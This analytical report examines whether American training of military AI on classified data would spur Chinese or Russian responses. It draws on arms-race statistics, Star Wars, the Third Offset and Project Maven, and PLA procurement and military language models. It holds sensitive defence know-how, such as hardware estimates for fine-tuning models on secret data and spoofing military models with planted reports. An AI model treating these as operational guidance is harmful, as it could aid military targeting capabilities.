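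Finding the real payoffs requires knowing what leaders in Washington, Beijing and Moscow think they would gain or lose, and those leaders have reasons to mislead each other about it. Each model also treats a state as one decision-maker, although a defence ministry, an intelligence service and an AI company may want different things from the same programme.

Richardson's reaction coefficients are easier to estimate, given a long enough record of both sides' arms. PRIO reports some statistical evidence that models like his fit military spending by India and Pakistan. No such record exists for training AI on classified data, because neither the United States nor its rivals publish what they spend on it.

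## What past arms races and US technical leads show

For older weapons, researchers have long records to study. Some have compared many arms races to look for a pattern, and others have examined how one rival responded to a particular American programme.

### Arms races and war

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, asked whether serious disputes between major powers ended in war more often after an arms race. He fitted a curve to each power's military spending to estimate how fast it was growing just before the dispute. He multiplied the two sides' growth rates and treated a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82 percent). Of the other 71, 3 did (4 percent).

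*Simple tests for arms races war* (2025) recounts several criticisms of this result. One is that the score multiplies the two sides' growth rates in spending, so it is 100 when both grow by 10 percent, but also when one grows by 25 percent and the other by an ordinary 4. Wallace also counted the world wars once for each pair of opposing powers, so a single war could account for several of his 26 cases.

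In 1983 the political scientist Paul Diehl recoded the disputes, counting a build-up only if both sides had taken part. He found that 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that almost 77 percent of the wars had no such build-up before them. Those percentages fit 3 wars in 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up, and 10 wars without one. With so few wars, reclassifying a handful changes the result.

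In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Susan Sample (1997) tested the competing measures of arming on the competing lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arming and escalation with every measure and list, and dropping the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. Wallace probably found a real association but exaggerated it.

All these studies began with disputes, which creates a further problem. If a build-up frightens a rival so much that no dispute breaks out, the case never enters the sample. Suppose that the true figures for 200 pairs of rivals were these:

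| | Build-up | No build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of rivals | 100 | 100 |
| Pairs that have a dispute | 20 | 60 |
| Pairs that go to war | 10 | 12 |
| Share of disputes that end in war | 50% | 20% |

Looking only at disputes would make build-ups seem dangerous, even though the pairs of countries with a build-up went to war slightly less often. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoided this problem by identifying arms races among long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed. It still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is fairly strong evidence against the idea that build-ups usually deter conflict.

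None of this shows that one side's build-up caused the other's. Two states may both arm because they claim the same territory, expect a war, or fear a third state. Wallace's definition of an arms race required the growth to come from the rivalry and not from domestic forces, but he measured only the growth. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers had yet to establish whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Writing about Greece and Turkey, Nioutsikos blames a stalemate in this research on the difficulty of measuring motives, which determine whether two build-ups are an arms race.

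The statistics also concern a different outcome, which is whether a dispute becomes a war. The question about classified-data training is whether an American programme changes a Chinese or Russian one. The studies could all be right about war even if the reaction to a rival's arms that Richardson described never occurred.

### Whether military AI spending amounts to a race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre applied Wallace's definition to military AI and concluded that there was no arms race. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but by more than 10 percent, and sometimes 20 or 25, in an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, which Scharre thought was far too little to qualify as an arms race.

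He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon. Most investment in it is private and has little to do with weapons. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. On this view, the state that makes the best use of AI across its economy may gain more military power in the long run than the one that buys the most AI weapons.

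A weakness of the spending argument is that Wallace's definition concerns growth, while 0.7 percent is AI research's share of the Pentagon's budget. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI research spending in a year and changed nothing else, its total budget would have grown by only 0.7 percent. AI spending would have had to rise about fifteenfold for the total to grow by 10 percent. Almost any new technology would fail this test in its early years, however hard states were competing over it. The test is especially likely to miss fine-tuning, which costs very little compared with ships and aircraft.

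In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military whose organisation can absorb the technology. The budget request for fiscal 2027 is a harder test of his view. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the Pentagon planned in April 2026 to spend nearly $55 billion on the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which develops drones and the software that lets them operate together. The request was about 240 times the $226 million the group received in fiscal 2026.

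The administration requested only $1 billion of that money in the ordinary budget. It wanted the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Congress first used reconciliation for defence appropriations in 2025, and Senator Susan Collins called relying on it a "terrible risk", according to Defense One (2026).

Congress has not provided the reconciliation funds. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reported in August that none of the congressional spending bills included them. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for the group. In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom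 America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

The Senate Appropriations Committee was more generous. Its *Defense, 2027* offers the group an additional $3 billion, spread across the services. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, the total would be about 7 percent of what the administration wanted. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for lasting priorities with one-time money. It adds that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of the law's defence funds.

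A stopgap law freezes Pentagon spending at earlier levels until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). The start-up money for Hegseth's new Autonomous Warfare Command also depends on the reconciliation bill, whose passage is doubtful (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

Even $1 billion would more than quadruple the group's budget in a year, which is certainly abnormal growth for one programme. But the money is for drones, and the group's director says all its systems are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much would go to AI, let alone to training models on secret data. The Pentagon's whole budget has grown much more slowly. It would rise from a little over $700 billion in 2020 to $1.07 trillion under the Senate bill, or about 6 percent a year before adjusting for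 inflation. Much of that rise would come in 2027, when growth could exceed 10 percent.

An arms race also requires a second country to take part. China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, faster than Scharre's normal range but below his threshold. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Russia's military spending rose by 38 percent in 2024, well above the threshold, but the war in Ukraine is enough to explain that increase. Budget totals therefore give little support to the idea of an AI arms race, but they do not rule one out, since a state could move money and engineers into AI without spending more overall.

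Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, disagree with Scharre and say that arms race dynamics are already observable. They point to the spread of battle-tested AI and to a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange knowledge. They use "arms race" more loosely than Wallace did, but they identify a cause that a two-country model leaves out. Smaller wars show every military which weapons work, so several states may build the same ones.

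The drone group's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, gave this kind of reason in September. In Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026), he cites Ukraine and American operations in the Middle East, and complains that an enemy can attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone. But the group also took over Replicator, a Biden-era effort to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. The group is a response to both China and the lessons of other wars, and the budget does not separate the two.

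The paper that Fudan University published in June, before Congress had acted on the request, cited the planned rise from $225 million to $55 billion. A planner in Beijing who took $55 billion as the size of the American programme would overestimate it at least thirteenfold if the Senate's version became law, and more than fiftyfold if the House's did. Chinese analysts can follow appropriations bills, but an early headline may influence them more than a committee table seven months later.

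Scharre's main worry is that belief in a race will lead militaries to skimp on testing. Politicians do use the race to argue against safety rules. Lawfare recounts that Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, has argued against burdening AI companies with such rules on the grounds that America must out-innovate China. But Scharre's best example of skimping did not involve a foreign rival. Developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. The programme's manager blamed the pressure to meet a funding deadline. The drone group, whose momentum depends on Congress, could face the same pressure whatever China does.

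### Star Wars and the Soviet response

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan announced research into defences that would destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. The literature on SDI relied almost entirely on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* instead used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990.

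Soviet leaders immediately denounced the speech as an attempt to take away their ability to retaliate, but very little happened inside the government. The commission that oversaw the defence industry scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could not link any of them to Reagan's plan. The Soviet leadership does not seem to have grasped the scale of the programme, which is unsurprising because Reagan did not formally establish it until January 1984.

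Soviet scientists soon judged the prospects of the US Strategic Defense Initiative accurately. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. Soviet engineers knew the difficulties from experience, having abandoned their own missile-defence laser in 1978 after it failed to perform.

The Soviet government approved a matching programme anyway. On 15 July 1985, more than two years after Reagan's speech, it authorised work on ground-based missile defences under the name D-20, and on space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons under the name SK-1000. It aimed to have the necessary technology by 1995 but did not commit to deploying it.

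Most of these projects were older than SDI. The Soviet Union had started the Skif space laser in 1976 and first approved the new Moscow missile defence system in 1978. SK-1000 also covered almost every Soviet space project then under way, including the Mir space station. Podvig thinks industry officials bundled the projects together to secure more reliable funding, and SDI gave those officials a better argument for work they already wanted to do.

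The clearest case of action and reaction in Podvig's account involves a different American weapon, an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft. The US Air Force tested it in January and November 1984. Two weeks after the November test, the Soviet government ordered a similar missile, called Kontakt, for the MiG-31 fighter. The timing and design both suggest copying, and Soviet industry justified the project by saying it had to have what the Americans had, but Kontakt never reached flight tests.

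The Soviet Union planned a cheaper response after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree on limits to SDI at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986. Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American defence. By July 1987, the defence ministries had a detailed plan. It called for missiles that had shorter engine burns, rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, and carried decoys. It also called for attacks on the defensive satellites. One design gave a heavy missile eight separate second stages, so that the defenders would face many targets while the engines were still firing.

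Most of this used proven technology and was relatively inexpensive. The missile countermeasures were contingency plans, and the Soviet Union put none of them into service at the time. Podvig argues that they still mattered because having them allowed Soviet leaders to drop their demand for limits on SDI and go ahead with cuts in nuclear weapons. Support for the matching programme faded in the same period. In February 1987, officials cancelled the weapons-related experiments on a test version of Skif because the tests might embarrass Soviet negotiators. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit in May, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

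Work on some Soviet countermeasures to SDI continued long after the United States had cut back the programme and the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1990, Soviet engineers twice flew a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defences, a project that had begun partly as a reply to SDI. Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to a new American missile defence plan.

Podvig found no evidence that SDI added substantially to the Soviet military burden, contrary to the popular account that it drew the Soviet Union into a race it could not afford. Few of the Soviet projects were new, and most never got beyond paper. Kataev's papers come from the party's defence-industry staff, so they may overstate the importance of the industry's lobbying. They are still much better evidence than speeches, which would have suggested an immediate and furious Soviet response.

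Twenty-eight months passed between Reagan's speech and the matching Soviet programme, and another two years before the countermeasures plan was ready. With the same delays, counted from the report of March 2026, a Chinese or Russian matching programme would begin in July 2028 and a countermeasures plan would be ready in 2030. Software is developed faster than missiles, but the lack of a visible response by December 2026 is very weak evidence that none is coming.

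### The Third Offset and Project Maven

In November 2014, the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for technologies that would restore an American lead over China and Russia, which had built large numbers of accurate missiles. Officials called it the Third Offset Strategy. Nuclear weapons had offset larger Soviet forces in the 1950s, and guided weapons and stealth aircraft had done so from the 1970s. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, centred the new effort on AI and autonomous systems. In April 2017, he set up Project Maven to use computer vision to find objects in drone video, and American forces were using it in the Middle East by the end of that year.

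China could learn a great deal about the strategy from public sources, because Work promoted it in speeches and openly discussed its possible consequences. Scharre quotes him asking how the United States should respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made decisions faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, described in her 2017 report *Battlefield Singularity* how closely officers and scholars of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) studied the American initiatives. She concluded that this study had shaped the PLA's early thinking about AI in war.

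In July 2017, the Chinese government published a national plan that aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and covered military uses. In October, Xi Jinping called for faster progress on military "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building forces and operations around AI. Coming so soon after the American ones, these moves look like a textbook reaction.

The dates fit other explanations equally well. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. According to Kania, the match made a deep impression on Chinese military strategists, who took it as a sign of what AI might do in command decisions. AlphaGo was a civilian project built in London, so the Pentagon could not have prevented its effect by keeping quiet about its own work. China also had fast-growing AI companies of its own, and the three months between the start of Project Maven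 and the release of China's national plan were too short for one to have inspired the other.

Chinese state support for the field began even earlier. In 1986, four senior scientists persuaded Deng Xiaoping to fund a high-technology programme, known as 863, that included intelligent computers and robots. They were worried about falling behind foreign programmes, notably SDI. An American programme can therefore prompt a rival to begin work that later looks purely domestic in origin. This makes it hard to say what China would have done without American action, because the answer depends on how far back one starts. Hagel's strategy was itself a response to Chinese missiles, many of which China had built to keep American ships and aircraft at a distance.

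China seems to have been more ready to match the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in missile defence, probably because China had the means to do it. Soviet industry lacked suitable lasers for Skif, while China had the engineers, companies and data to attempt most of what Project Maven did.

Kania provides good evidence of what PLA authors read, but much weaker evidence of why the government spent money. An officer who wants funds for AI has a strong incentive to cite an American programme, as Soviet designers did in 1985. Most plausibly, the Third Offset influenced the vocabulary and perhaps the timing of a Chinese effort that would have happened anyway. The PLA might have chosen somewhat different applications if Work had said less.

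Information about US military AI still flows freely. Fudan's paper reported that the Maven system had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. It took the figure from a press account of remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief at a public exhibition. Such results may interest a rival more than the technology behind them, and the Pentagon has its own reasons to publicize the results.

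### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would abandon biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without asking for anything in return. American scientists had spent more than two decades building a sophisticated programme. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little to a country with nuclear arms, and that further American work could show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

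Before Nixon's decision, Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, but the Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. Soviet negotiators dropped that condition in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975, binding the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The treaty would have been hard to conclude while the United States was still making biological weapons, though Nixon's decision was not its only cause.

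The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. In the early 1970s, Soviet leaders expanded their secret programme and created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed weapons under cover of medical and agricultural research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's extent only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

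Soviet leaders did not know whether Nixon's announcement was true. Many Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme, as the Soviets were hiding their own. The United States may have encouraged that belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later described an FBI operation that used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of continuing secret work. If those reports had any influence, they made American restraint less credible to Moscow.

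The Soviet Union would probably have continued its biological weapons programme whatever Nixon did. Its military had worked on such weapons since the 1920s. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history of the programme also describes how leading Soviet biologists promoted the military promise of genetic engineering, partly to revive a science that Stalin's favoured agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, had crippled. In the terms of Richardson's equations, the Soviet Union had strong reasons of its own to arm, and they remained when American arms fell to zero.

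The Soviet programme does not show that American restraint was a mistake. The United States gave up biological weapons it did not think it needed, and the treaty made them illegitimate for less secretive states. A continued American programme might also have led to an even larger Soviet one. A public American promise not to train models on classified data might likewise help to bring about an agreement. But without some way of checking, the United States would still know little about what China or Russia was doing, especially since a training run is easier to hide than an anthrax factory.

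### How far three cases go

Soviet countermeasures to SDI were cheap because the system had to stop thousands of warheads, while the Soviet Union needed only some to get through. Soviet engineers also knew roughly how the defences would work. A military model trained on secret reports may be similarly vulnerable if a rival can plant false reports or disguise the objects the model has learned to recognise. But the rival would know less about the model than Soviet engineers knew about lasers, and could not easily tell whether a trick had worked. The Soviet case makes a cheap response to military AI plausible, but it does not show that the response would succeed.

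Specialists in the Soviet missile and biological weapons programmes wanted to do the work before the United States gave them an argument for it. There are hints of something similar in Kania's sources on China. This evidence counts against treating a government as a single player, which is what game theorists do. An American announcement may therefore help one faction win money or speed up its schedule, as happened with Skif in 1985, without creating a new programme.

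These three cases are a small, non-random sample. All are famous and left a record of what the rival did, so the sample favours large reactions and exposed secrets over American programmes that rivals ignored. The Soviet Union is the rival in two of them. Only the Third Offset concerns China or AI, and it has the thinnest evidence about motives.

Other cases could easily point the other way. After the United States used atomic bombs in 1945, the Soviet Union built its own within four years, at enormous cost and with the help of a stolen design. It also followed the United States in putting several warheads on one missile. Poison gas is a case without an American lead. Scharre notes that Germany's interest in it during the First World War came partly from fear of French work on gas. Both sides ended up with a weapon that increased suffering without giving either much advantage.

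Historians can now tell which parts of the Soviet missile programme were reactions to the United States and which came from habit, because they can read dated internal memoranda. Nobody outside the Chinese and Russian governments has equivalent records for military AI.

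## Chinese procurement records and military writings

Outsiders do not have the PLA's internal memoranda, but they do have tender notices, journal articles and patent applications from the PLA and its suppliers, all of them with dates. By November 2023, more than two years before the Pentagon's plan became public, researchers at a PLA academy were writing about the difficulty of training language models on state secrets. Chinese interest in training on classified data therefore did not begin in response to that plan, although the plan may still affect how fast China moves.

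### Intelligentization

Chinese leaders describe military modernisation as three stages, each building on the last. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, defines the stages. Mechanisation supplies modern weapons, informatization connects them and turns their output into data, and intelligentization uses AI to manage the data and speed up decisions. Xi Jinping set out the three stages in 2020, with a world-class military as the goal for the middle of the century.

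Chinese leaders also have nearer-term goals for 2027, which they privately adopted in late 2019, according to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (December 2025). These include being able to win a war over Taiwan. By 2021, PLA writers were discussing "multi-domain precision warfare", which would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in American forces and strike them quickly.

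Much of this planning responds to American power. PLA writers call the United States the "strong enemy", and the Pentagon believes that Chinese leaders began revising their top-level military strategy in late 2022, partly in response to American strategy documents. The strategy is secret, so the Pentagon infers its contents from other PLA writings. It also has some interest in finding that China is preoccupied with the United States. But the inference is reasonable, since a war over Taiwan could well involve American forces.

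Even if the Pentagon stopped training AI on classified data, Chinese planners would still want AI to deal with American submarines, alliances and nuclear weapons. A Chinese effort to use AI against American power in general is therefore not necessarily a response to that training programme.

### What the PLA asked companies to build

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). In each request, a military unit described something it wanted and invited companies to bid.

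The researchers used keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out AI-related requests from a larger collection of procurement documents. The model also translated the requests and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, looking for work on command, intelligence, surveillance, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and checked the translations against the Chinese text.

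They give no figures for the share of requests that concerned intelligence, decision support or data fusion (combining readings from different sensors). They thought counting would mislead, because some requests were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. Instead they describe where they saw effort concentrated, notably in tracking ships and detecting submarines. Most targeting requests dealt with finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few with assessing the damage after a strike.

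Individual requests are often specific. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar, spot camouflaged soldiers, translate Ukrainian documents, or predict political events from news and social media. Another requested a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes.

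Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is interested in detecting submarines because American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones. They give a more domestic reason for its interest in decision support: the PLA does not trust its own officers' judgement. The PLA calls this problem the "five incapables", which, according to Wang and colleagues, refers to officers who struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. In Richardson's equations, the submarine detector would count as a reaction to a rival's arms, while the decision aid would count mostly as a motive that would remain even if the rival had no arms.

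The figure of 9,000 probably overstates the number of separate AI projects in these public records. CSET counted data labelling and hardware that might use AI as AI-related procurement, and it included doubtful cases in areas such as cyber operations. It also collected both early notices of intent and formal tenders, so one project could appear more than once. But the collection leaves out all classified requests, and a project to train a model on intelligence reports is the sort of work a unit might keep out of a public tender.

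A request is good evidence that a unit wanted something on a particular date, but it is not evidence that a company delivered it or that it worked. Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the requests were for trials that the PLA expected to fail fairly often. CSET found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards for the same two years, fewer than a third of the number of requests. Some awards may not have been made public, and even a signed contract does not show that soldiers used the product.

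The study would be difficult for anyone else to check. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity.

### Military language models

The Chinese company DataExa launched a military language model called Tianji in 2023. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, a China: Technosphere newsletter article that relies largely on the company's own material, lists the model's functions as answering military questions, planning missions, allocating forces, optimising operations and compiling intelligence. Tianji comes in versions with 7, 14, 72 and more than 130 billion parameters. The first three sizes match versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models, so DataExa may have adapted those rather than trained its own from scratch.

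DataExa's customer list includes the army, navy, air force and rocket force. The company says that one regional command uses Tianji to organise the transport of ammunition, and that a joint command centre cut to eight seconds the sequence that starts with assessing a threat and ends with assessing the damage from an attack. Most missiles take longer than that to reach a target, so the figure must leave out flight time or come from a simulation. It gives little idea of how the system would perform in a war.

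In June 2024, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described a version of an American model, Meta's Llama 13B, that they had specialised for open-source military intelligence. *Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 study by the American security company Recorded Future, reports that the researchers thought existing language models invented too many facts to be used directly for such work. They hoped a specialised model could help with analysis, planning and training.

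The Chinese company DeepSeek became the PLA's favoured supplier in 2025. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, analysed several hundred PLA tenders from that year. DroneXL (2025) reported that a dozen of them mentioned DeepSeek and only one mentioned Qwen. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders, according to its investigation carried in NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*.

A January 2026 letter from the House Select Committee on China cites Jamestown's evidence that military hospitals and mobilisation planners had begun to use DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate documents, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range connected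 to DeepSeek, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download one, run it on an isolated network and fine-tune it. The PLA can therefore train a model on classified data more easily than the Pentagon can when it works with companies that keep their weights private. A PLA institute can do this without telling DeepSeek, so there might be no contract or negotiation for a reporter to discover.

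### Evidence of training on Chinese secrets

No known public source proves that the PLA has trained a language model on its own classified data, but there is much stronger evidence that it wants to.

In November 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science considered how generative AI could help with intelligence on foreign defence technology. According to Recorded Future, one obstacle they listed was a shortage of suitable text for training language models, including the difficulty of using state secrets and sensitive intelligence. They recommended building better text collections and models, and introducing the technology gradually. They had therefore already considered training on classified data and found it difficult, perhaps for the same reasons that concern American lawyers and security officers.

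In December 2024, a state-owned defence research institute applied for a patent on a method of training a military language model with reports from human agents, intercepted signals, satellite and map data, technical intelligence and open sources. The institute said the model could then support every stage of intelligence work. The application is the closest known Chinese parallel to the Pentagon's plan, and it came 15 months earlier. But an applicant can describe a method without having the data or a working model, and Recorded Future did not test the technical claims in the documents it studied.

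DataExa's claims about Tianji are more direct but harder to interpret. The company says that its sources include intercepted signals and human intelligence. China: Technosphere says in one place that the model was trained on these sources, and in another only that the company draws on them. If Tianji only looks up intelligence reports when a user asks a question, this is retrieval rather than training. The sample questions do not show which is the case, since questions such as which aircraft fly from a Nimitz-class carrier can be answered without secret reports.

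The largest version of Tianji appears to run on six Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, or 384 gigabytes in total. Its 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the model fits. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2,080 gigabytes, because the computer must also store corrections and running averages. A customer with this machine could therefore run Tianji on secret documents but could not retrain all of it. Methods that train a small set of extra weights and leave the original ones unchanged need less memory and might just fit.

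*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises the most recent evidence, a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The committees found that the PLA had explored using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax on isolated internal networks to write software and build AI agents. This evidence also concerns where models run, so it is closer to the American network agreements of May 2026 than to the plan to train models on classified data.

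Recorded Future judges it very likely that the PLA and its suppliers have adapted language models for intelligence work. They could have done so using only public text, as the Llama researchers apparently did. The evidence for adaptation is good, but the only evidence that anyone used secret reports is a proposal and an ambiguous sales claim.

### What China has to train on

The PLA has not fought a war for decades and has never fought one with its present weapons and organisation, so Hegseth's boast about two decades of American operational data has some basis. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. They found that PLA researchers complained that real-world data were scarce and poorly integrated. The PLA researchers lacked good data about underwater conditions, where sensors perform badly, and about complicated air combat.

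China can also collect useful data without fighting. The Pentagon counted more than 359 Chinese intelligence and surveillance satellites in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018. China also watches foreign ships and aircraft with patrol vessels, aircraft and long-range radars. Years of peacetime recordings from the western Pacific could be more useful than American drone video from Afghanistan for recognising an American destroyer or the sound of a submarine. Many of the requests in the CSET study were for collecting such records, including data on ocean noise, salinity, water temperature and ordinary shipping traffic. Engineers need to know what a normal sea looks and sounds like before they can train a model to notice an unusual object in it.

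Peacetime data are less useful for predicting how an enemy will behave under attack. American crews may switch off radars, use decoys or change their routes in a war, and a model trained on their peacetime habits could then fail. PLA exercises are supposed to help fill this gap. The Pentagon describes professional "blue forces" that copy American equipment, organisation and tactics so that Chinese units can practise against them. Wang and colleagues consider exercises and actual combat the best ways to gather the missing data, and suggest that foreign analysts watch exercises for signs of progress.

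Simulation is cheaper and can produce as many battles as a researcher wants. PLA researchers propose using synthetic data to supplement small real datasets, and the Pentagon thinks the PLA is almost certainly working to add AI to its wargames. But synthetic data can carry the assumptions of the simulator's designers. If they wrongly believe that American commanders retreat after losing a carrier, every simulated American commander may do so. A model trained on those battles will learn the same mistake, and more simulated battles won't correct it. Exercises have the same weakness if the officers playing the Americans misunderstand them.

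Other PLA researchers try to work with less data. They use models with fewer parameters, fine-tune on small samples, or correct for interference in underwater and aerial recordings. These methods suit narrow tasks such as recognising a type of radar. It is much less clear that they could teach a model to plan a campaign, because there may be only a handful of relevant modern wars to learn from.

Open sources are plentiful by comparison. Some PLA units asked for tools to collect news, social media, think-tank reports, policy changes and data about businesses. The outputs of American models are another source of training text. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reported a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents in which military researchers had used them. A language model can learn a great deal about American forces from all this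 material, even though none of it is secret.

Chinese companies hold data that a military could not easily collect itself. The state encourages them to work with the PLA through a policy called military-civil fusion, and the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support intelligence work. CSET's award notices name 1,560 organisations, so the PLA's suppliers extend well beyond a few old state arsenals. Wang and colleagues expect military logistics to benefit from automated factories, self-driving vehicles and commercial drones. Company data will probably help more with warehouses, translation and surveillance than with submarine warfare, because delivery firms don't have recordings of American submarines.

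### Chips and the size of a training run

American export controls limit China's access to the chips best suited to training AI. WireScreen, a company that tracks Chinese businesses, found that the controls led to failed tenders and shortages but did not cut off the PLA's supply. One banned Nvidia chip, the A100, appeared in 177 procurement records. According to the Pentagon, Huawei also got around the controls on manufacturing by using shell companies to obtain about two million pieces of silicon for its own AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

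Nvidia replies that the quantities in PLA tenders are tiny. A spokesman quoted by Tom's Hardware said that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips. That is a fair point about training a leading model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing model can take far fewer. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with two open models, the larger of which had 70 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning of the larger model would need about 1,120 gigabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. Sixteen standard H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, have 1,280.

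The laboratory wanted to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, and it may have intended only to run the two models. Still, the request shows that a single laboratory could plausibly obtain enough hardware to train a fairly large model on secret data. Chip controls seem more likely to hold back the Chinese companies that build the original models than a laboratory like this one. Because the PLA adapts what those companies release, the controls could also make the PLA's models worse. McFaul and Bresnick make this argument for keeping the controls, though they acknowledge that tenders cannot show how widely the PLA uses American chips.

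### Progress and doubt

The case that China is closing the gap rests on the number and speed of the PLA's experiments. In CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), written for *Foreign Affairs*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul described experiments that, according to The Decoder's summary, range from unmanned combat vehicles to target acquisition on land, at sea and in space. They think better American models do not guarantee a better American military, because the PLA could be faster at putting good enough models to use. The Pentagon judged that Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024.

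The Pentagon also now sees more ways China might use large language models. Its previous annual report emphasised deepfakes, which could make up for the PLA's shortage of staff with foreign-language skills, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. The 2025 report adds help with cyber operations and military decisions, but it also says the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare.

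Wang and colleagues found that PLA units in several regions described using AI to manage warehouses and supplies. On speeding up combat decisions or getting many machines to fight together, the PLA's own publications contained only concepts and no concrete results. In January 2026, after the period they reviewed, state television reported that researchers at a PLA university were testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. A televised test does not establish that the software would work in battle while an enemy is jamming the signals.

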